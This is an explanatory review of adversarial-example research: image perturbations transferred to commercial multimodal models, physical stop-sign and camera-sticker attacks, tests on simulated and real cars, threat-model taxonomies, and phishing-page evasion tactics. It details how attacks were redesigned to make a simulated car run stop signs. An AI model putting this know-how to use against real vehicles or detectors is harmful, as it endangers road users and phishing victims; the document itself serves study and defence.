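Shahgir and colleagues reduce the number of steps such attacks need. They trained a network called SPARK on 50,400 pairs of ImageNet pictures to produce a perturbation directly, which a conventional attack can then refine. Each test set had 1,000 new pairs. On open models, the strongest conventional attack reached a success rate of 61.6 per cent after 300 steps from a random start and 63.4 per cent after 50 steps from SPARK's output. SPARK alone reached 54.9 per cent. On three current commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol,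 Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, starting from SPARK's output added 4.4 percentage points to the success rate of the strongest version of that attack. The models' reasoning was switched off or set low, so the results may not hold for a model that reasons at length about a picture.

The lower percentages do not show that models have become more robust since 2025, because the victims, pictures and surrogates all differ.

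Shahgir and colleagues also have a protective use in mind, in which the owner of a picture adds the perturbation to stop AI systems from reading or copying it. The owner has to choose the perturbation before putting the picture online. Anyone who wants to read the picture can then try one model after another, including models built later.

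## From an image file to a camera and a working system

An adversarial image that fools a classifier as a file may have no effect on a machine that uses the classifier. Most research on this problem uses road signs. To succeed, a sticker on a stop sign has to fool the classifier through a car's camera, keep fooling it as the car approaches, and make the car drive on when it should stop. In one simulation, an attack that hid a stop sign 71 per cent of the time, by the usual measure, never made the car drive past it.

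### Four steps from file to failure

Let M mean that the image file fools the model, C that a photograph of the printed image still fools it, T that the error lasts over enough video frames, and A that the error changes what the machine does. The probability that all four happen is

$$P(M, C, T, A) = P(M)\; P(C \mid M)\; P(T \mid M, C)\; P(A \mid M, C, T)$$

Each factor is the success rate among the images that passed every earlier step. Suppose an attacker designs 1,000 stickers for stop signs, with the following invented results.

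| Step | Success rate at this step | Designs left |
|---|---|---|
| **The file fools the model** | 90% | 900 |
| **The photograph still fools it** | 60% | 540 |
| **The error lasts over enough frames** | 25% | 135 |
| **The car fails to stop** | 40% | 54 |

The attack succeeds on 90 per cent of files but only 5.4 per cent of the time on the road. Raising the first step's success rate to 100 per cent would raise the final rate to 6 per cent, while doubling the third step's rate would raise it to 10.8 per cent. Both calculations assume that the other rates stay the same, which they may not. In the 2016 photograph experiment, for example, selecting images that the classifier got confidently wrong as files reduced the share of iterative attacks that still worked after the images were photographed.

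Multiplying rates from separate papers usually gives a wrong answer, because each paper starts with its own images, not the ones that passed the previous step. The product also leaves out images that fail as files but fool the model once photographed. Some of the 54 failures might have happened even with a clean sign, so a test of a whole system also needs runs with clean signs.

### What the attack software counts as a success

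Even the first rate can be wrong, because attack software often works on the preprocessed numbers that enter the neural network and may return numbers that no real input could produce.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a network at the particle-physics laboratory CERN. The network helps staff align a crystal that steers stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. It classifies short series of readings from two radiation monitors rather than images, but image systems also process their input, for example by cropping and resizing it.

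Before the network receives a stretch of readings, the software rescales each monitor's values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then adds zeros at the front to reach a fixed length. An attack on the processed numbers can alter those zeros or shift the average, which no sensor reading could do.

Fink and colleagues converted each apparent success back into sensor readings and ran it through the real processing. They counted it as a success only if the change to the readings was within the permitted limits and the network still gave a different label. The table shows the results on 296 stretches of readings, using two common attack programs, Foolbox and ART.

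| What the attack takes into account | Program | Success reported | Success after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None of the processing** | Foolbox | 90.5% | 23.3% |
| **All of it** | Foolbox | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| **Rescaling but not the added zeros** | ART | 28.4% | 8.1% |
| **Added zeros, but rescaling treated as fixed** | ART | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| **All of it** | ART | 16.2% | 16.2% |

In the first row, about three-quarters of the reported successes failed the check. The ART results also show that ignoring the processing can weaken an attack. The attack that ignored the added zeros reported the most successes but had the fewest real ones, half as many as the attack that took everything into account. It presumably made changes that the processing then removed.

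The two Foolbox attacks are harder to compare because they had different constraints. The attack that ignored the processing could disturb the two monitors independently, while the other had to apply most of the disturbance to both at once, as real fluctuations in the beam would.

### A sign seen from changing distances

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that most attacks on self-driving cars would fail because a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and each view produces a different pattern of pixels.

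Lu and colleagues attacked YOLO, an object detector, which finds and labels each object in a scene rather than giving the whole picture one label as a classifier does. The attack succeeds if the detector no longer reports the stop sign. They made adversarial versions of 100 photographed stop signs, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from two distances. Because the prints were small, these distances are equivalent to a few metres from a real sign. They allowed large changes, up to 51 units out of 255 for the fast method. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected. L-BFGS is an older attack that searches for a small change that produces a chosen output.

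| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 65% | 28% |
| **Fast method** | 57% | 29% |
| **Iterative method** | 29% | 27% |
| **L-BFGS** | 34% | 33% |

The iterative method cut detection by more than half at 0.5 metres. It made almost no difference at 1.5 metres, but YOLO already missed 72 per cent of the clean signs at that distance, so few detected signs remained for an attack to hide.

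Distance did not always weaken the attack, either. Lu and colleagues made another 30 signs by attacking a separate sign classifier, then showed them to YOLO. When the attack used the fast method, YOLO detected 47 per cent of these signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 67 per cent of clean ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of clean ones. They suggest that these patterns were coarser and therefore easier to see from further away.

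Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. On one approach, it mistook an adversarial sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it correctly in all the others. They concluded that a car could avoid such errors by using the majority result from recent frames.

All these attacks optimised each sign for a single view, so the experiment left open whether an attacker could design a pattern for many views at once. Lu and colleagues raised this question themselves.

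### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered it the same month with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of lighting, and looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\big]$$

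The source image is x, and t is a transformation drawn at random from T. The first term is high when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label a high average probability across the views. The second term subtracts a penalty for visible differences, d, scaled by λ. At each step, the attack draws new transformations and averages the gradient over them. For a solid object, x′ is the pattern on its surface, and t produces a picture of the object from a random angle.

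Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the network used in the 2016 photograph experiment, and picked the target labels at random. The table shows how the network labelled the transformed views.

| Test | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 flat images, simulated views** | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| **200 solid objects, simulated views** | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
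| **3D-printed turtle, target "rifle"** | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| **3D-printed baseball, target "espresso"** | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The last two rows each describe 100 photographs of one object. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs. This does not mean that the method would work on 82 per cent of turtles. Results for the simulated objects varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

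The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the camera alone does not explain the errors. When the classifier did not label the turtle a rifle, its most common labels were "revolver" and "holster", which also points to the attack.

The method is not guaranteed to work for views outside T, and a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the image. For the printed objects, T included every rotation, but the greatest camera distance was only 20 per cent more than the smallest. When a car approaches a stop sign from 30 metres to 5, the sign becomes six times as wide in the picture. Athalye and colleagues therefore answered the objection about angle more fully than the one about distance. They also attacked a classifier, which does not have to find the object first.

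### Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a road-sign classifier give it a specific wrong label. The classifier gave that label in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames taken from a moving vehicle.

Lu's group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The sticker test had used pictures cropped to the sign and resized before classification. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and it places the box around the sign inexactly, which is likely to disturb the pattern. The stickers did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, another standard detector, and the group saw no evidence that any physical pattern could.

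Two months later, three members of the group, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Their method also worked on physical objects, but it needed large changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with patterns that a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) used posters and stickers to make detectors overlook a real stop sign, and other stickers to make them report one that did not exist.

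Lu's group was right that patterns optimised for a single view tend to fail on the road, but wrong to expect detectors to be much safer. Attackers did give up subtlety. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the stickered signs are easy to see and that making one takes more skill than knocking the sign over.

### A sticker on the camera

An attacker with access to the camera can attack the classifier without altering the sign. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, placed a mostly transparent sticker with six small dots over the lens. Each dot appears as a faint blur in the picture. The same dots have to work from every angle and distance, because the attacker cannot adjust them from frame to frame.

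A printer cannot reproduce every pattern an attack might compute, so the researchers first measured what it could produce. They printed single dots, photographed a scene with and without each one, and fitted a model of the blur each dot caused. They then searched only over dot positions and ten printable colours. Without these limits, one digital pattern made the network label 83 per cent of street signs as projectors, but its dots were too opaque and too bright to print on a transparent sticker.

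They tested the stickers on ResNet-50, whose parameters they had, with five videos of 1,000 frames each.

| Object | Target label | Frames with target label | Frames with correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keyboard** | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| **Keyboard** | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| **Stop sign** | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| **Stop sign** | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
| **Coffee mug** | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

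The average success rate is just over 52 per cent, which is enough to defeat the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed. The classifier assigns the target label to more than half the frames in four of the five videos, and in the fifth it assigns the target label more often than the correct one.

On ImageNet pictures, digital versions of the first and third stickers succeeded only 36 and 34 per cent of the time. These rates may be lower than in the videos because each video shows a single object from many angles, whereas ImageNet contains many different keyboards and street signs. Li, Schmidt and Kolter report no results for videos without a sticker, so some of the frames given a wrong label other than the target may be ordinary errors. Frames given the target label are better evidence that the stickers worked, because the network never gave those labels to the clean ImageNet pictures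 of keyboards and street signs.

### Whether the car still stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign make a car break the law. They printed signs from published attacks, filmed them outdoors at distances from 45 metres to 4, and measured how often a detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they ran a simulated car with software for tracking, planning and braking, and randomly deleted sign detections at those rates.

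They tried five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. The car never crossed the stop line, although the most successful attack averaged a 71.2 per cent success rate. That average is misleading, as the attack's detection rates on YOLO v2 show.

| Distance | Clean sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| **4–5 m** | 100% | 58.2% |
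| **5–10 m** | 100% | 90.0% |
| **10–15 m** | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| **15–20 m** | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| **20–45 m (five ranges)** | 0% | 0–0.1% |

The detector never found the clean sign beyond 20 metres, but the average includes all five of those ranges as almost complete successes for the attack. In the four nearer ranges, the detector missed the attacked sign 35 per cent of the time on average and the clean sign 24 per cent. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

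At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the attack has to make the system lose the sign before the car is that close. This is difficult because the tracking software drops a sign only after the detector misses it in several consecutive frames, 6 in Baidu's Apollo driving system and 40 in one research design. If the detector misses the sign in 90 per cent of frames, independently, the chance of it missing 6 given frames in a row is 53 per cent, but the chance of it missing 40 in a row is only 1.5 per cent.

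Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. They optimised only for distances between the braking point and the furthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign. They also changed how often the attack practises on each size of sign. For a sign of width L at distance D, and a camera of focal length f, the width in the picture is s = fL/D. A car at constant speed spends the same time on every metre of road, so the sizes it sees have the distribution

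$$p(s) \;\propto\; \left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right| = \frac{fL}{s^2}$$

A width of 100 pixels is therefore a quarter as common as a width of 50, whereas earlier attacks were trained on all sizes equally often.

The two changes together raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The table shows the speed at which each redesigned attack did best.

| Detector | Speed | Average success, original | Average success, redesigned | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
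|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **YOLO v2** | 25 mph | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% |
| **YOLO v3** | 30 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 100% |
| **YOLO v5** | 35 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 100% |

An attack with an average success rate of 62.3 per cent made the car run the stop sign every time, while one with a rate of 71.2 per cent against another detector never did. The outcome depends on whether the misses come one after another at the right distance from the sign. It also depends on speed, since a slower car can stop in a shorter distance. At 25 miles per hour, the redesigned attacks caused violations in only 40 per cent of runs with YOLO v3 and 10 per cent with YOLO v5.

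With other tracking and braking settings, the original attack on YOLO v5 did cause violations, in 18 per cent of runs on average at 35 miles per hour. A T-shirt patterned to hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47 per cent of runs, and a redesigned version in 82 per cent. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions.

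The simulation may also underestimate the attacks, because it deletes each detection independently. Real misses probably cluster, since neighbouring frames look alike, and this makes long runs of misses more common. Fink and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately produce such a run in their sensor data by using one disturbance to change the labels of a series of overlapping stretches. On the other hand, the simulated attacker had the detector's parameters, which an outsider would not have for a commercial car.

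### Commercial cars that remember signs

Much of the same group later tested real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from leading brands. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one that does both, which gave five functions to test. They printed signs using three published hiding attacks, each made on two surrogate detectors, so each function faced six designs, for 30 combinations in all.

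They drove past each sign three times and counted a success if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the clean signs every time. The attack failed on all three runs in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on all three in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for transfer to other research models.

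Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function. Someone who rented that model and tried all six designs would have found two that worked every time. All six failed on each of the other four functions. The 6.67 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for any particular car.

Tests on a single car can mislead for the same reason. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. One of the three hiding attacks had also worked on a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four of these cars.

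The researchers suspected that the cars' memory was protecting them. To test this, they showed each car a clean sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still reacted to the sign every time. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object from memory within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

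Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has m opportunities to memorise a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at opportunity j with probability f_j. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If the opportunities are independent,

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

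With five opportunities and a 50 per cent chance at each, the attacker hides a real sign 3 per cent of the time and fakes one 97 per cent of the time. As with repeated tries, the two figures would be closer together if the attack tended to succeed at all five or fail at all five.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to detection rates they had measured on research detectors whose parameters the attacker knew. At speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour, the estimated success of the three hiding attacks fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent, and from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent. A version of the second attack that creates a false sign succeeded on only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success against a car with memory is 87.6 per cent.

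The number of opportunities is

$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

where d is the distance over which the car can detect a clean sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to memorise the sign. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour, the limit in the rooftop car park they used for safety, and this probably made the signs harder to hide than they would be in traffic. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car has about 13 opportunities at 5 miles per hour and about 2 at 30. An attack with a 90 per cent chance at each opportunity would then hide the sign 24 per cent of the time at the lower speed and 79 per cent at the higher.

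Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six designs, and the function that two designs defeated does have a memory. The car without memory probably resisted the designs because patterns made on the surrogate detectors did not transfer to its software.

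## Attackers who may submit any image

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any distance. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down and some junctions that need a sign don't have one.

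Most tests of defences exclude attacks with arbitrary images by requiring the attacker to start from a given picture and stay within a perturbation budget. A classifier that does well in these tests may do very badly against an attacker without those limits. In one test, a classifier with the strongest known defence for handwritten digits misclassified every picture when the attacker could change the background freely.

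### Five kinds of permitted input

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| Permitted input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Indistinguishable change** | A given picture, altered so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| **Content-preserving change** | A given picture or video, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
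| **Non-suspicious input** | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| **Content-constrained input** | Anything with a certain kind of content | Spam that still advertises the product |
| **Unconstrained input** | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing pirate's viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a thick border or a recording of somebody's television screen. Pirates already use such tricks. The harasser described earlier, who wants to post pictures of one particular person, also has to preserve the content but doesn't need to hide the changes.

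In the disguise example, every member of a group is on a list of banned faces, and the group needs to get only one of them inside. They can choose whom to send and which disguise that person wears, as long as the guards see an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. If there are no guards, that person can wear anything.

Spammers often build a picture from scratch, so there is no source image against which to measure a change. Content trolls, who will post any objectionable picture, fall in the same category. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has even more freedom, because nobody else is watching and the input can look like anything.

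In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example for the first row. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, because the attack may go unnoticed for longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can usually try a visible one or start from another picture.

They also examined the examples that papers on defences use to justify studying small changes, and found that the attacker usually has a better option. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat both the software and the reviewer. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded entrance would do better to wear a good mask, which might also fool the guard, than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

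Even so, more than fifty of the papers they reviewed appeared to use rules that come closest to the first row.

### Submitting ordinary pictures until one fails

In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, because the pictures can come from the collection that researchers use to measure accuracy.

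If the classifier mislabels a fraction e of ordinary pictures, the attacker must try an average of 1/e pictures to find the first error. The table applies this formula to the clean accuracies Bunzel reported for the best ordinary classifiers and the most robust ones.

| Classifier | Errors on ordinary pictures | Pictures needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet, best ordinary** | 9.0% | 11 |
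| **ImageNet, most robust** | 21.2% | 5 |
| **CIFAR-10, best ordinary** | 0.5% | 200 |
| **CIFAR-10, most robust** | 6.4% | 16 |

Hardening a classifier makes this attack more than twice as easy on ImageNet and about 13 times as easy on CIFAR-10. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed also increased errors on clean images, which made those classifiers more vulnerable to an attacker who submits images without altering them.

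No classifier with an error rate e above zero is safe from an attacker who can search without limit. If the attacker's tries are independent, the chance of at least one error approaches 1 as the number of pictures grows, and it reaches 95 per cent after about 3/e pictures. For a classifier that errs once in a million pictures, that is about three million pictures, which an attacker with a copy of the classifier could test at home.

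A guided search can be far quicker. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which the classifier's error rate was below one in 100 million, yet an attacker could reliably find errors. The classifier was already about as robust to small changes as its error rate allowed, so it could become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. Nobody has shown that the same is true of photographs.

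The relevant error rate depends on what the attacker wants. The content troll needs objectionable pictures that the filter lets through and has no use for harmless ones that it blocks. A defence could therefore increase errors overall and still let fewer objectionable pictures through. The test set attack is nearly useless to the harasser, who needs to get one particular picture past the filter.

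People without any training in machine learning carry out much the same attack for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Some users staged their pictures, such as one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, while others photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone. Similarly, Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading image-recognition model tagged the picture only as "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial image because he went looking for a strange setting that would fool the model.

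### Changing the background or drawing a line

Gilmer and colleagues tested how the best defence then known for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, coped with larger changes. The defence's designers had trained it to withstand changes in pixel brightness of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts.

The first attack changed only the background. Gilmer and colleagues counted a pixel as part of the digit if it was brighter than 0.7 or lay within two steps, horizontally or vertically, of a pixel that was. The attacker could set all other pixels to any value. A person could still read the digit, but the classifier's robust accuracy was 0 per cent.

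Using a larger budget would not solve the problem. The background changes are so big that any budget large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. A classifier that gave the same label to every image within that budget would have to label some sevens as ones. Gilmer and colleagues therefore think that further progress in defending against small changes is unlikely to stop this attack.

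The second attack needed no access to the classifier's parameters, design or training data. It drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still gave the right answer. It needed a median of six queries to find an error. If every line had the same chance of working on every digit, that chance would be roughly 11 to 13 per cent, but it probably varies from digit to digit.

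These were quick tests of one classifier on very simple pictures, and its designers had not trained it to resist either attack. The results show that robustness to small changes need not carry over to large ones, but not how a classifier trained on lines and altered backgrounds would perform. Gilmer and colleagues suggest finding out by training a classifier on some families of content-preserving changes and testing it on others left out of training.

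### Errors that are easy to find and reuse

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it in a separate passage. Gilmer and colleagues argue in the main text that a classifier that makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that the share usually matters less than whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against many models.

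The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces exactly one altered image for any given source image and budget. That image is a negligible share of all the images within the budget, but most undefended classifiers are very likely to misclassify it. An attacker can therefore produce errors on demand, even if nearly all the other images within the budget are harmless.

Suppose filter X misses 5 per cent of banned pictures in no obvious pattern, while filter Y misses only 1 per cent but also misses any banned picture with a certain border. Y does better on a test with ordinary pictures. An attacker who knows about the border would much rather face Y, because adding the border gets any banned picture through and the attacker can share it with others. The test set attack finds errors in X more quickly than in Y, but each error gets only one picture through.

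Both sides agree that designers should test a classifier under the conditions it will face in use. They differ on what an ordinary test set shows about those conditions. Gilmer and colleagues regard a drop in clean accuracy as a security cost unless the designers can justify it. Goodfellow thinks it is too optimistic to assume no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume one always is.

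Small changes are also practical to study, because researchers can reuse the source images' labels instead of having people check every altered picture. Goodfellow compares this problem to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He considers the problem useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but says it is not a model of real security threats.

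According to Gilmer and colleagues, work on this simple problem had not, by 2018, produced the hoped-for solutions to harder ones. The best defences trained directly on the type of change used in the test, and their robustness did not seem to extend to other types. Small changes also cover very little of what an attacker could submit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) estimates that about one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ of all possible images lies within 16 units of at least one picture in an ImageNet test set, although the paper's own formula gives about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Either figure exaggerates the problem, because nearly all possible images look like random static and would be of little use to most attackers.

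In *Attacks That Matter*, Carlini (2021) judges papers on defences more by whether they teach researchers something new than by whether the defence holds. By that standard, a paper on small changes can be worthwhile even if no criminal would use the attack. He also urges researchers to attack and defend real systems, and notes that these measures of small change don't matter for malware.

### How often an attacker must be present

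The most robust ImageNet classifier, as mentioned earlier, makes fewer errors than an ordinary one only when more than about 16 per cent of pictures are adversarial. Such thresholds come from a short calculation. Let q be the share of incoming pictures that are adversarial. Write A₀ and R₀ for the clean and robust accuracy of the ordinary classifier, and A_d and R_d for those of the defended one. If all errors are equally costly, the defended classifier is better when

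$$(1-q)\,A_d + q\,R_d \;>\; (1-q)\,A_0 + q\,R_0$$

Solving for q gives

$$q \;>\; \frac{A_0 - A_d}{(A_0 - A_d) + (R_d - R_0)}$$

The numerator is the accuracy lost on clean pictures, and the second term in the denominator is the accuracy gained on attacked ones.

Goodfellow applies this reasoning to two ImageNet defences, ALP and M-PGD, and an undefended classifier. ALP becomes a better choice than the undefended classifier when at least 7.1 per cent of pictures are adversarial, which implies that ALP gained about 13 times as much accuracy on attacked pictures as it lost on clean ones. M-PGD was more accurate than ALP on clean pictures and more robust than the undefended classifier, but either ALP or the undefended classifier did better than M-PGD at every share of attacked pictures.

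The 16 per cent threshold for the most robust ImageNet classifier depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to about 2 per cent if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. If the two do equal harm but someone finds a stronger attack that halves the classifier's robust accuracy, the threshold rises to 28 per cent. Goodfellow warns about stronger attacks because measured robust accuracy is usually an upper limit on the true figure.

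He also notes that a more vulnerable classifier may attract more attacks, which would strengthen the case for a defence. But the calculation assumes that attackers make small changes of the kind the defence resists. If they instead submit ordinary pictures that the classifier gets wrong, the defended classifier does worse on their pictures too, so more attackers of this kind make the defence less worthwhile.

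### A contest in which one mistake loses

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with no limit on how the attacker makes the image. The classifier has to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. If it ever calls an obvious bird a bicycle, or the reverse, it loses.

Under the rules, attackers get the classifier's parameters and code. The organisers show each submitted picture to at least three people and reject it unless all of them are certain whether it shows a bird or a bicycle. The object must be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture. These requirements prevent attackers from winning with an ambiguous picture such as Goodfellow's apple, which his own family could not identify with certainty.

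A classifier may abstain on as many attacked pictures as it likes. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the rules require it to answer at least 80 per cent of a private set of clean pictures, and every answer must be correct. The first classifier to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

This is a much harder standard than robust accuracy. A team could submit up to ten pictures a day, or 900 in 90 days, and could test as many as it liked on its own first, then submit only those that worked. Even without that testing, a classifier that failed on one submission in 1,300 would have only an even chance of getting through one team's 900 submissions without failing.

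Before the contest, the organisers held a warm-up with three fixed attacks: rotating and shifting the picture, SPSA with a limited budget, and the boundary attack, which moves along the border between two labels. The table, taken from the contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, shows accuracy when a classifier may abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

| Classifier | Clean | Rotated and shifted | SPSA | Boundary attack |
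|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary, trained on the contest's pictures (October 2018)** | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| **Ordinary, trained on ImageNet (September 2018)** | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| **TRADESv2 (January 2019)** | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| **LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019)** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It took 15 months for an entry to achieve a perfect score against attacks that could not adapt to it, and such a score is weak evidence about attackers who can adapt. Brown and colleagues had shown that a few lines of code could completely defeat the warm-up's two pixel-changing attacks by adding random noise to the picture and rounding the classifier's probabilities to 0 or 1. This does not work against the rotation attack, which tries each rotation. A perfect result on 1,000 pictures is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, whereas the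 contest would have allowed no errors.

The contest itself, which would have tested whether a classifier could survive 90 days of unrestricted attack, appears never to have started. In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were checking the perfect entry and preparing to launch the full version. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project's files last changed in September 2020, and the April notice was still in place four years later.

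### What criminals do

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, for evidence that criminals use the methods in research papers. They found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

They then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real companies' websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

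In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), two researchers examined 100 of the phishing pages and tried to work out how each one had confused the detector. The company's name appeared in a different style on 25 pages, 13 had no logo, 12 had a different logo, and 11 had a stretched one. None of these changes requires a gradient. The researchers had to guess at the intention, because only the criminals know whether they stretched a logo to fool a detector or out of carelessness.

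This evidence is also limited because the company supplied pages about which its detector was uncertain. A successful gradient attack might make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, and the sample would not include that page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found similar tactics. It tested seven detectors on 451,514 phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. These detectors compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. The researchers analysed 6,000 failures by hand and found that attackers had removed logos, changed the logos' colours, or taken out the login form that some detectors look for. One page spelled "facebook" in capitals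 and a different font.

Some detectors performed badly even without a clever attacker. PhishZoo caught 78 per cent of phishing pages, but it also flagged 93 per cent of legitimate ones and identified the imitated brand only 13 per cent of the time. Ji and colleagues also tried making small computed changes to logos. These changes also worked, including against detectors they were not computed for, so criminals who avoid them must have some reason other than ineffectiveness.

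Criminals may avoid adversarial images because simpler tactics cost less. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers who count only queries overlook the time people spend on an attack. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, and only three gave a cost in money.

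Fooling the classifier may also achieve little by itself. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block most large-scale activity, such as long series of test queries, before it reaches the deep-learning model at the end. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered it.

### When the picture also has to work on people

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool its victim. Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested this with 470 participants. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw altered ones, and both groups also saw legitimate pages. The researchers had made some of the altered pages, using four kinds of change that each evaded a detector they had built. Three of the four fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. The fourth added spelling mistakes, which people noticed more often.

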